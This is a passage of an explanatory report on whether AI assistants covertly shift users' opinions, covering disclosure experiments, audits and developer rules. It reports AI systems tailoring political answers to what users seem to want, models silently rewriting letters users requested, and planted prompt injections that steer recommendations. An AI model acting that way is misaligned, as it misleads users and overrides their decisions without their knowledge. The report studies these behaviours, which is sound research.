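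The wording of the warnings may matter too. Orchinik and Rand warned people that a model might mislead them by emphasising one side, which implies that they should look for the other. A "Sponsored" label identifies a product but doesn't warn people that the assistant tends to describe the alternatives badly. However, telling people the direction of the slant as well made no clear difference in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, although many participants could probably tell which side the AI was on once it began to argue. Vicente and Matute also got quite different results from two experiments with the same wording, so something other than wording can change the results.

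Chance can explain a surprising amount of the disagreement. The table shows roughly what share of the AI's influence each disclosure removed. The figures are calculated from the studies' results, and the ranges leave out uncertainty about how large the influence was without the disclosure. A negative number means influence was greater with the disclosure.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Share of influence removed | Approximate range |
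|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Notice and "Sponsored" labels | 17% | −11% to 44% |
| Greubel and colleagues | The chatbot's bank has an interest | 3% | −23% to 29% |
| Orchinik and Rand, using points | AI may persuade or be selective | 24% | 9% to 40% |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | AI can be wrong or biased | 49% | 11% to 87% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | The same | 10% | −28% to 47% |

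(For Vicente and Matute, the figures are for the period when the AI was on, and assume that people working alone would have misclassified 4% of the problem samples in both experiments.)

Any reduction between 11% and 29% lies within all five ranges, so a "significant" result in one experiment and a "non-significant" result in another needn't contradict each other. This overlap doesn't prove that there is one true effect, since the tasks and disclosures were so different and Orchinik and Rand's own figure of 48% falls outside it.

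The writing study could fit the same pattern. If a warning removed a quarter of a half-point shift on the five-point scale, the difference would be about an eighth of a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,450 people with a warning and 1,450 without, assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.2. The study had 2,582 participants in total, including those who wrote without an assistant. Even if knowing people's earlier opinions halved the number required, to about 1,450 in total, the 1,097 people in its second experiment would not have been enough.

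A study would need only about 360 people in each group to detect a warning that halved the shift, or about 180 if it also measured their opinions beforehand. The writing study is therefore much better evidence against a large protective effect than against a small one. The disagreement is about whether a warning can remove half of an assistant's influence or only a modest part. To find out whether this depends on the type of assistant, researchers would have to give the same warning about the same topic to people who write with suggestions and people who talk to a chatbot.

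### What disclosure can be expected to do

A short warning will probably reduce an assistant's influence somewhat, but people who read it will still be influenced. In the e-book experiment, removing a quarter of the persuasive assistant's effect would have reduced sponsored choices from 61% to about 53%, which is still nearly twice the share with the neutral assistant. Changing the assistant's instructions had a much larger effect than telling shoppers about them.

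A general warning can accompany any assistant, but a specific one can be written only after someone has discovered the direction of the slant, which rules it out for many of the slants that arise by accident in training. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by nearly as much as the specific one did, although the comparison was imprecise.

A general warning could also make people reject good advice. The tissue experiments showed little sign of this, since warned participants were about as accurate as the others on samples that the AI classified correctly. But they could check the AI's answer against the picture. A voter who hears an accurate but unfamiliar statistic, or an investor who doesn't understand fund fees, can't check so easily. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether their warning would weaken persuasion that helps people, such as correcting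 a false belief.

People in all these experiments also saw the warning during a single session. Someone who sees the same notice every time she opens an assistant may stop reading it or learn from experience what it means.

Disclosure can be useful even if it barely changes what users decide. A shopper who knows that an assistant earns money from its recommendations can choose a different one, and a regulator can compare what a company discloses with what its assistant does. Salvi and colleagues suggest going further, with measures that don't require the shopper to notice anything: separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors examine system prompts, or restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use.

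## How far do the experiments carry over to everyday use?

Participants in these experiments typically used a strongly slanted assistant once, for pay, on a topic the researchers had chosen. Ana uses hers whenever she writes, on topics she chooses, and its slant may be weak. Some of these differences make the laboratory figures overstate everyday influence, and others make them understate it.

### The slant, the topic and the hurry

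The slant in the 2023 experiment was deliberately strong, with 86% of the assistants' full sentences supporting the assigned side and at most 6% supporting the other. An everyday assistant that supported the car closure in 60% of its sentences and opposed it in 40% would lean by 20 percentage points instead of at least 80. Nobody has shown that influence is proportional to the lean, but if it were, an attitude shift of d = 0.2 would shrink to about 0.05, and researchers would need more than 6,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. The actual shift could be larger than this estimate, because a mild slant gives people less to object to.

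A slant can have some effect even when it is weak and unintended. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbot summaries of historical events changed readers' opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) calls the shifts subtle and adds that they can occur even when the chatbot's information is accurate.

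Experiments on unfamiliar topics also overstate the effect on issues where people have firm views. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the shift on the Massachusetts ballot proposal reached double digits on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of only about two to four points for the presidential candidates, who were much better known. But people often consult an assistant because they know little about something, so results from unfamiliar topics may be a fair guide to those conversations.

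The effect of hurrying is less clear. Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. The fastest writers' posts shifted about twice as far as those of slower writers (0.38 against 0.20). If hurrying caused this difference, the overall figure is too high for someone carefully writing a letter to a councillor. It may be about right for someone answering messages between meetings, since people often use autocomplete to save time. These figures measure what people wrote, and the effect on their attitudes may depend less on speed.

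Participants also had less at stake because they wrote on a mock discussion page. Ana's neighbours may read her comment, so she might check the suggestions more carefully. But once she has argued for the closure in public, she has more reason to stand by it.

### How much people use the assistant

Many experiments require a minimum amount of conversation. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* counted only people who exchanged at least six messages with the chatbot. Of 514 recruits, 178 dropped out because of connection errors, too few exchanges or an unfinished survey. If the people who gave up were the least interested in the chatbot's replies, the results overstate its effect on everyone who might open it.

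People sometimes keep talking to a chatbot when they don't have to. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave after two exchanges without losing their fixed payment, but conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. Still, these people had already set time aside for a paid study. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), most people who answered a follow-up survey had stopped using their assigned chatbot once the assignment ended. Four weeks after the study, only 14 of the 65 respondents in the chatbot group said they had continued using it at all. People may keep using an assistant for longer if they chose it themselves.

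For political conversations, the most important difference between the experiments and everyday use could be that many users never have such conversations. If only one user in twenty ever does, the 2025 study's average shift of 9.4 points falls to less than half a point when averaged over all users. The correction should be smaller for autocomplete, because suggestions appear while people are writing for their own reasons.

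On the other hand, Jakesch and colleagues argue that a single session underestimates the effect even a weak slant could have, because people use assistants repeatedly. But the shift may not grow in proportion to the number of sessions, since the assistant may repeat arguments the user has already considered and its slant may become easier to recognise. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

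Participants also answered the final survey before they could hear much from anyone else. Ana might read a newspaper article against the closure that evening, or argue about it with her sister. So the laboratory figures are too high if the assistant is one of many sources. But if she asks the assistant instead of reading the newspaper, its influence could be larger than in an experiment, because she also misses the arguments she would have read there.

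### Answering to please the researchers

A demand effect occurs when participants give the answers they think researchers want. It would make the laboratory figures too high for everyday use, since everyday users like Ana have no researcher to please.

In the 2023 experiment, only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Most thought it concerned their views on social media or how they used writing assistants. This is some evidence against the explanation that participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Jakesch and colleagues add that most participants considered the suggestions balanced, so they would not have known which answer that was. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the survey questions about awareness, which may have missed some people who noticed the slant. Participants could also have suspected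 the real purpose but mentioned only a more obvious one.

Participants could also comply without guessing the study's purpose, which the 14% figure doesn't address. A participant who has just written that social media brings people together may not want to contradict herself a few minutes later in front of the same researchers, so she could adjust her survey answer without changing her mind. The unrelated questions in the 2026 writing study would not have stopped participants from wanting to seem consistent.

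Some researchers use a cover story, which can hide the hypothesis. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) told participants that they were contributing opinions for AI training and used a "role-playing game" to assign each person a side to argue. Participants can still see that the same questions appear before and after the conversation.

Measuring opinions again after a long delay is better protection against participants only telling researchers what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of their 2026 effect remained months later, which they argue is hard to explain by such answers. This is convincing for the part that remained, but most of the effect had disappeared, and the follow-up can't show how much of the lost part was opinion change that faded and how much was never opinion change. The chatbots in that study also argued openly, so participants could guess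 their purpose more easily than they could guess a writing assistant's.

### How long a shift lasts

Both writing studies measured attitudes only shortly after the task. Jakesch and colleagues called the shift "likely transient" when discussing the ethics of their experiment, but did not measure it again. They later invited participants back to hear the findings explained, and 1,469 people from the main experiment and its pilot studies took part. Repeating the attitude question before the explanation would have shown whether the shift had lasted.

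Researchers have also followed up with participants in other chatbot experiments. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot discussing either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot try to change people's moral judgements. The table shows which effects remained at follow-up in these experiments and in the larger ones on political persuasion.

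| Experiment | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | One week | A difference of about d = 0.15 in warmth toward Republicans |
| Teng and colleagues | Two weeks | The whole shift |
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | One month | About a third of the shift |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% of the shift |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% of the shift |
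| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

In the longest follow-up, which covered 2,782 people, the AI had moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, and 1.9 points remained five months later (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but a lasting effect of some size seems likely. Most of the loss probably happened early. If 40% of the shift had survived each month, only about 1% would have been left after five months, well below the 14% that remained. This comparison is rough because the 40% and 14% figures come from studies that used different models and issues.

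The result from Teng and colleagues looks like an exception. Their 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. For comparison, participants discussed other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

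When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. Over those two weeks, ratings after the neutral conversations also fell by 0.17 points, from 5.55 to 5.38. The effect of the persuasion therefore stayed the same size, though Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger over time.

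With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. Some people may also have remembered their second rating and repeated it. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also found no decline among 400 people after two weeks. However, it measured how willing people said they were to accept that they might be wrong, not whether they had adopted a view that a chatbot favoured.

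Teng and colleagues come closest to following up on influence that people had not noticed. But their only evidence that participants didn't notice is that they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. A participant could feel that way and still know that the persuasive chatbot was arguing for leniency.

These results may not apply to writing suggestions. A voter who heard an open argument may later remember where her reasons came from and reconsider them. Ana may think the reasons in her post were always her own, which could make the shift in her attitude last longer. But if her attitude moved only because one side's arguments were fresh in her mind, the shift could disappear within days. If writing suggestions lost influence at the same rate as the political chatbots, a shift of d = 0.2 would shrink to 14% of its original size, or about 0.03. Researchers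 would need about 20,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, so an ordinary follow-up would probably find nothing whether or not any of the shift remained.

### Repeating an AI's mistakes

People can keep making an assistant's mistakes after it stops helping them. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* with the same kind of tissue samples they later used to study warnings. In their second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type, and 99 people classified them alone. Both groups then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

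While the AI was on, the assisted group misclassified 35% of the samples of that type, compared with 6% in the group working alone. After it was turned off, the assisted group misclassified 18% and the other group 5%. Five of the later samples contained equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer, and the AI had never classified any like them. The assisted group put an average of 2.9 of these five in the category the AI's errors had favoured, compared with 2.2 in the other group. This suggests that some people had learned a rule from the AI, as well as needing time to start looking carefully again.

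In the third experiment, people who used the AI first misclassified 37% of the problem samples with it and 33% when they later worked without it. Another group started without the AI and misclassified only 7%, but this rose to 37% when they used it, so practising alone first didn't protect them from these errors.

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can affect people "in the long term", but their participants went straight from one phase to the next. The experiments show that the influence can continue after the AI's help ends, but they didn't test whether it lasts for weeks. As in their later study, many participants had noticed the AI's errors (58% of the assisted group in the second experiment and about 81% of participants in the third).

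The later face-judging experiment by Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect. Participants changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and the AI's bias also carried over into the answers they gave before seeing the AI's answer. As in the tissue experiments, researchers measured this during the task, not weeks later.

These tasks had right answers, so errors were easy to measure. The results may apply less directly to opinions, because a person can already have reasons for a view on car-free streets but not for one on coloured cells. In real work, feedback might eventually expose an AI's errors, but Ana will never get feedback showing that her opinion about the closure was wrong.

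### Studies outside the laboratory

No field or long-term study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether everyday use of an AI assistant changes people's attitudes without their noticing.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some patients received a link to a chatbot for a medical visit, which expired immediately afterwards. Three to six months after the experiment ended, the chatbot had no detectable effect on how often these patients sought care, but its effect on medical testing persisted. One exposure may have changed what patients asked their doctors for, or they may have continued to consult other AI tools. The result shows that AI advice can have lasting effects outside a laboratory, but it is limited to medical care and does not show whether patients noticed being influenced.

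In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people talked to AI characters, one of them a beluga, about sustainable consumption, and 287 returned about two months later. The researchers measured environmental attitudes as well as product choices. However, it was fairly obvious that the beluga favored sustainable products. The companion-chatbot experiment lasted longer than one session, but it studied habits and social effects, not changes of opinion.

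Researchers could study unnoticed influence by telling volunteers that a writing assistant might favour some views, then having them use it for two months. They would randomly assign volunteers to assistants with opposite slants, and a separate team would survey the volunteers on many topics before and after. Telling volunteers about a possible slant would probably reduce the effect somewhat, but hiding the possibility would raise the same objections as the Reddit experiment.

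### One slant or many

An effect too small to matter to one person can matter when many people use the same assistant. Suppose Ana's city holds a referendum on the closure. All 400,000 voters take part, and without any AI influence 197,000 would vote for it and 203,000 against. Suppose also that 300,000 of them use an assistant whose suggestions favour the closure, and that a net two in every 100 users switch to voting for it. If the shift lasts until polling day, 6,000 votes change sides and the closure passes by 203,000 to 197,000. This two-point shift is a fifth of the ten-point difference in the 2023 survey.

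The net number of extra votes for the closure is:

300,000 × 0.02 × (share of users whose assistant favours it − share whose assistant opposes it)

| Assistants in use | Extra votes for | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favour the closure | 6,000 | 203,000 to 197,000 | Passes |
| Two-thirds favour it, one-third oppose it | 2,000 | 199,000 to 201,000 | Fails |
| Half favour it, half oppose it | 0 | 197,000 to 203,000 | Fails |

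If every assistant favours the closure, the slant moves only 1.5% of voters, but that is enough to change the result. A poll of 1,000 people probably wouldn't reveal the shift, because its margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If some assistants favour the closure and others oppose it, they influence at least as many individuals, but their effects partly or wholly cancel in the total. In this city, the closure would pass only if more than three-quarters of users had an assistant that favoured it.

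Science News raises the same concern about many people using one biased model. Having several companies to choose from doesn't guarantee that slants will cancel out, because their models may lean the same way. The 18 models that Potter and colleagues tested leaned the same way on the presidential candidates.

The calculation also leaves out people who never use an assistant but read what others wrote with one. Jakesch and colleagues point out that their experiment did not measure this effect either, and that text containing the views a model tends to produce may become training data for later models. Either effect would make the laboratory figures too low for a whole population, even if they were accurate for each user.

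## What is known about covert steering by assistants now in use?

Suppose a newspaper claims that a company's writing assistant has been covertly steering Ana and her neighbours toward the car closure. To support the claim, it would need evidence of four things:

1. The assistant's suggestions favour the closure.
2. Somebody wanted them to.
3. That person or company hid this from users.
4. The suggestions changed what some users thought or did.

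None of the four follows from the others. The laboratory experiments show that the fourth can happen, but they don't show whether any company has tried it.

### Slants that depend on who is asking

Auditors usually test a model for political slant by giving it a questionnaire and scoring its answers. Most of these audits place leading models on the left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) got the same result from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then repeated the questions, adding one sentence about who was asking.

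The test used the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Without the extra sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model, when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

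Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models' usual left lean comes partly from fitting answers to what a presumed questioner wants to hear. When asked who was probably asking the questions, the models mostly named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. This is weak evidence about the cause because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. A model could also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Under either explanation, a single questionnaire from an unidentified questioner is a poor guide to what a particular user will read.

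In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested whether the same thing happens when users reveal their politics in conversation. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six models, the user mentioned a political view during small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The models differed widely on abortion. GPT-5.5 took a position with most users and moved toward whatever view the user held. Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, almost never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, but it did not move toward their views. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

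All six models agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back from agreeing on abortion were capable of it. On climate change and Nazism, most models took the same position with every user, although Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Grok's answers on gun control also leaned toward the user's likely view when the user had revealed only a view on abortion.

An average score can hide very different behavior. Suppose auditors rate answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A model that refuses everyone, a model that gives everyone a balanced answer, and a model that gives liberals answers rated 9 and conservatives answers rated 1 can all average 5. Only the third model gives slanted answers, and nobody could see that from a single conversation.

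Timoneda accessed the three commercial models through the interface that other companies use to build products, not through the ChatGPT, Claude or Grok apps. The apps add the developer's own system prompt, which can change political answers, so Ana might get different results on her phone. An assistant that agrees with everyone may also harden the views people already have, but that is a different problem from moving them toward a view somebody else chose.

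### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers also test for slant, and their results look more reassuring. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of bias, such as covering one side more fully or presenting a political opinion as its own. The worst of OpenAI's older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

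OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That share is of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, nearly 10% of political responses could be biased without contradicting the estimate. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search.

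Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending its Republican rival. A model scores well if it helps equally with both. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's two models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the comparison isn't quite fair, as Anthropic partly concedes.

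One of Anthropic's models did the grading. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the two models agreed on 92% of judgements about even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Both models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. One source of disagreement, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, was that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anyone designing such a test has to decide whether a polite evasion counts as fair treatment.

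The company tests and the academic audits contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because they define refusal differently. Anthropic counted a refusal when a model declined the task, which its own models did in 3% to 5% of cases. Timoneda counted any answer that took no position as a refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to take no position on abortion, so the unexpected result is that 35% of strongly conservative users did get one. Timoneda also tested a newer model over several turns, while Anthropic tested single answers.

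The disagreement over whether liberal or conservative prompts shift answers more is harder to resolve. OpenAI found that heated liberal questions moved its models further from neutrality than heated conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found that stating a conservative identity moved answers much further than stating a progressive one. Their models started on the left of the scale, so they had more room to move right, and emotional language may affect models differently from a calm statement of party. Nobody has yet given the same models both kinds of prompt and scored the answers in the same way.

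### Changes to Grok's instructions

An audit can show that a model's answers lean one way, but not that anyone intended this. The clearest evidence of intent comes from changes to system prompts, and the best-known cases involve Grok.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

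In July, one of those published prompts told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok posted antisemitic messages within days, and xAI removed that instruction. The company later blamed the posts mainly on old instructions that a software update had reactivated.

The February case comes closest to covert steering. Somebody inside the company deliberately slanted answers about its owner, Musk, and users learned of it only because they extracted the prompt. No one measured whether it changed anybody's opinion of him. The May instruction was just as deliberate, but it was clumsy and easy to notice because it also affected answers on unrelated topics. If it had taken effect only when someone asked about South Africa, many users would probably have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary view. The known cases are therefore likely to be the careless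 ones, and we can infer little from their number about how many careful ones exist, if any.

Grok's longer drift is different because xAI was open about its political aim. Timoneda recounts that xAI's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke", and that by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the model stopped agreeing with liberal users about abortion but kept agreeing with conservative ones, while its average position hardly moved. This fits the company's stated aim, but individual users may still not know about that aim, since it doesn't appear in the answers.

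Companies that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's standards for political even-handedness don't bind them. Ana's writing assistant could come from such a company, and an audit of Claude itself would not reveal what the company had added.

### Paid and planted recommendations

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for some users in the United States. It said the ads would appear below the answer, labeled and clearly separated from it, and that advertisers would not influence the answer. Anthropic responded in February by promising to keep Claude free of ads.

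An advertisement that matches OpenAI's description is not covert steering, because the user can see that somebody paid for it. In the e-book experiment, sponsorship mattered mainly when it changed the wording, so OpenAI's promise about its answers is more important than the label. That promise is also harder to check, because a user can't see whether the paragraph above the label would have read differently without an advertiser. OpenAI could test this by generating answers to the same questions with and without a sponsor available and having independent readers compare them.

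Outsiders can also try to influence an assistant's recommendations without the developer's consent. When an assistant searches the web, it may read pages that a seller has filled with praise or hidden instructions. Security researchers call the hidden instructions prompt injection. If it works, the seller has covertly steered the user, and the company that runs the assistant is also a victim.

Developers have become better at blocking these attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the technical report published with the model) describes a contest in which experts tried to get several leading models to follow hidden instructions. Between 0.19% and 14.29% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The contest involved assistants that use tools, write code or operate a computer, so these rates may not apply to a hidden sentence that praises a brand. A model can learn to refuse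 to send out someone's passwords, but recommending a hotel is a normal part of its job, so a planted recommendation may be harder to block.

### Do ordinary assistants move their users?

Most experiments on persuasion use a model that researchers have told to persuade or to favour a side. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, that were told only to act as discussion partners. The 4,088 American participants rated a set of policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked with a model for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. A quarter of them, the control group, talked about travel instead.

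Opinions shifted more after the policy conversations than after the travel conversations, though less than in experiments where the model is trying to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their view on something. As in the older study by Potter and colleagues, the models shifted opinions without being asked to, and many users acknowledged the change. The six models did not clearly differ in how they shifted opinions, even though participants enjoyed some of them much more than others.

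Hewitt and colleagues mainly wanted to find a standard for acceptable influence. If an assistant explains a tax proposal and a user changes her mind, few people would object, but they might disagree about which changes are improvements. The researchers avoided this problem by using deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts from competing sides, and then states its views again. They took four American polls from 2019 to 2023 and tested whether the models moved opinion on each proposal in the same direction that deliberation had.

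On average they did. The correlation was statistically significant both for proposals on US policy (p = 0.02) and for proposals about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The control group showed no clear correlation, but it was only a third as large, so its estimates were noisier. The researchers don't report a direct test of the difference between the groups.

The models did worse than the polls at narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Deliberation had narrowed it by about 0.3 points, whereas conversations with a model left it unchanged. Participants' views also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, which would fit the audits, but they didn't test this.

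The benchmark is attractive as a standard because people who disagree about taxes may still agree that a well-run discussion is a fair way to form a view. But it would be poor at detecting covert steering, because a correlation is unaffected by a constant shift. Suppose that deliberation raised support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points, and an assistant raised it by 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The correlation would be perfect, even though the assistant had added a full point each time. An operator could also steer users on a single proposal, such as one about regulating its own products, and barely affect a correlation across dozens. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large divergences one by one, especially those that benefit the company behind the model. They also warn against training models to match the polls, and acknowledge that an assistant could produce the same shift as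 deliberation by less respectable means.

### An assistant that changes the letter

An assistant can also steer someone for what looks like her own good. Suppose Ana spends weeks telling an assistant how much her residents' association means to her, then asks it to write her resignation letter. The assistant could write the letter, say openly that it would rather not, or write a softer letter asking for a break and hand it over without comment.

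In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested how models respond when a user's request contradicts the earlier conversation. In one scenario, an executive spent ten rounds discussing with a model a senior employee, Alex, whom he had removed. He then asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted the position they had reached. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Claude usually asked the user to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters.

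Users can see when a model refuses or objects, but 71 of the 197 letters that the models did write contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or conciliatory phrases. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep his company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained the email he asked for, while 45 withheld it and 36 contained an email that announced something else, such as a pause before selling shares to the public later. GPT-5.4 announced something else in 13 of its 15 runs and Gemini in 11.

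Nobody is known to have wanted these substitutions, though they look like covert steering. They arose from the earlier conversation, and the executive and the founder were both simulated users. Yang's results cover what the letters contained, but not how often the model told the user about a change. A change is not covert if the assistant discloses it, for example by writing "I've described this as a pause, so let me know if you want it to be final."

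Yang then tested what people do when the assistant says nothing. In an imaginary investment task, 360 participants wrote a letter in support of a startup with a scripted assistant, learned that a leading investor had pulled out, and asked for a letter cancelling their own investment. The assistant responded in one of six ways:

| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
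|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the requested letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Reopened the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its opinion | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 12% | 75% | 13% |

The assistant's open objections stopped many people from sending a letter, but everyone who sent one sent the letter they had asked for. When the assistant silently substituted a different letter, as many people sent a letter as when it complied, but most of them sent the wrong one, even though the whole text was on the screen and anyone who pointed out the error received a corrected version.

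It is less clear that participants failed to notice the substitution. They rated the substituting assistant no more likely than the compliant one to have questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. But someone who saw that the letter said "suspend" could still give those ratings, because the assistant had not questioned anything. Yang also points to 11 people who sent the suspension letter and then said they wanted to cancel. This is less persuasive because mismatches were also common in the group whose assistant complied. In that group, 53 people sent a cancellation letter, but only 34 of the 60 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, so at least 19 sent a letter that didn't match the intention they reported.

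Participants seem to have cared little about a decision the scenario required of them, and may have accepted any sensible letter. They also couldn't edit the text themselves. People cancelling a real investment would probably read more carefully, though perhaps not when the message is routine and the assistant has always been reliable.

### What the developers' rules say

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules against this kind of substitution. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model decline all or part of a task without always giving its reasons, but requires it to be open about declining. Claude must not deliver a "watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise", which Anthropic calls a form of dishonesty. OpenAI's Model Spec lets an assistant offer a narrower or safer version of what the user wanted, as long as it makes this clear. Under the heading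 "Don't have an agenda", the Spec also forbids the assistant from steering users toward aims of its own, including by leaving out viewpoints.

Anthropic gives an example of the behaviour it wants. A tester asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a message encouraging people to register to vote, and one line implied that it might already be too late. The model rewrote the line and explained that the original wording could discourage the people the user wanted to reach. It changed the text for the user's good, as in Yang's scenarios, but the user could restore the original. This single case from the company's own tests doesn't show how often the model explains its changes.

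Yang's experiments are the closest to an outside test of compliance, though they weren't designed as one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly objected openly, which satisfies the honesty rule even if it frustrates the user. The GPT models seldom objected, but GPT-5.4 often replaced the founder's decision, which would break OpenAI's rule whenever the model didn't mention the change. A proper test would record what the model told the user as well as what it wrote.

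Anthropic appears to have made one exception to openness. In *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion of the company's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a commenter quotes a passage saying that Anthropic limits Claude's effectiveness on requests for help in building advanced language models, and that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". If the second-hand quotation is accurate, the company disclosed the practice in general but hides it in each conversation. A researcher who received poor advice would not know whether the model had failed or been deliberately limited. The stated purpose is to avoid speeding up competitors, not to change anyone's opinions, but the practice is hard to reconcile with a rule against pretending.

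Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's account of even-handedness explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. His audit found the largest differences in these cases.

### What EU law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The ban applies when an AI system meets all of these conditions:

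- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

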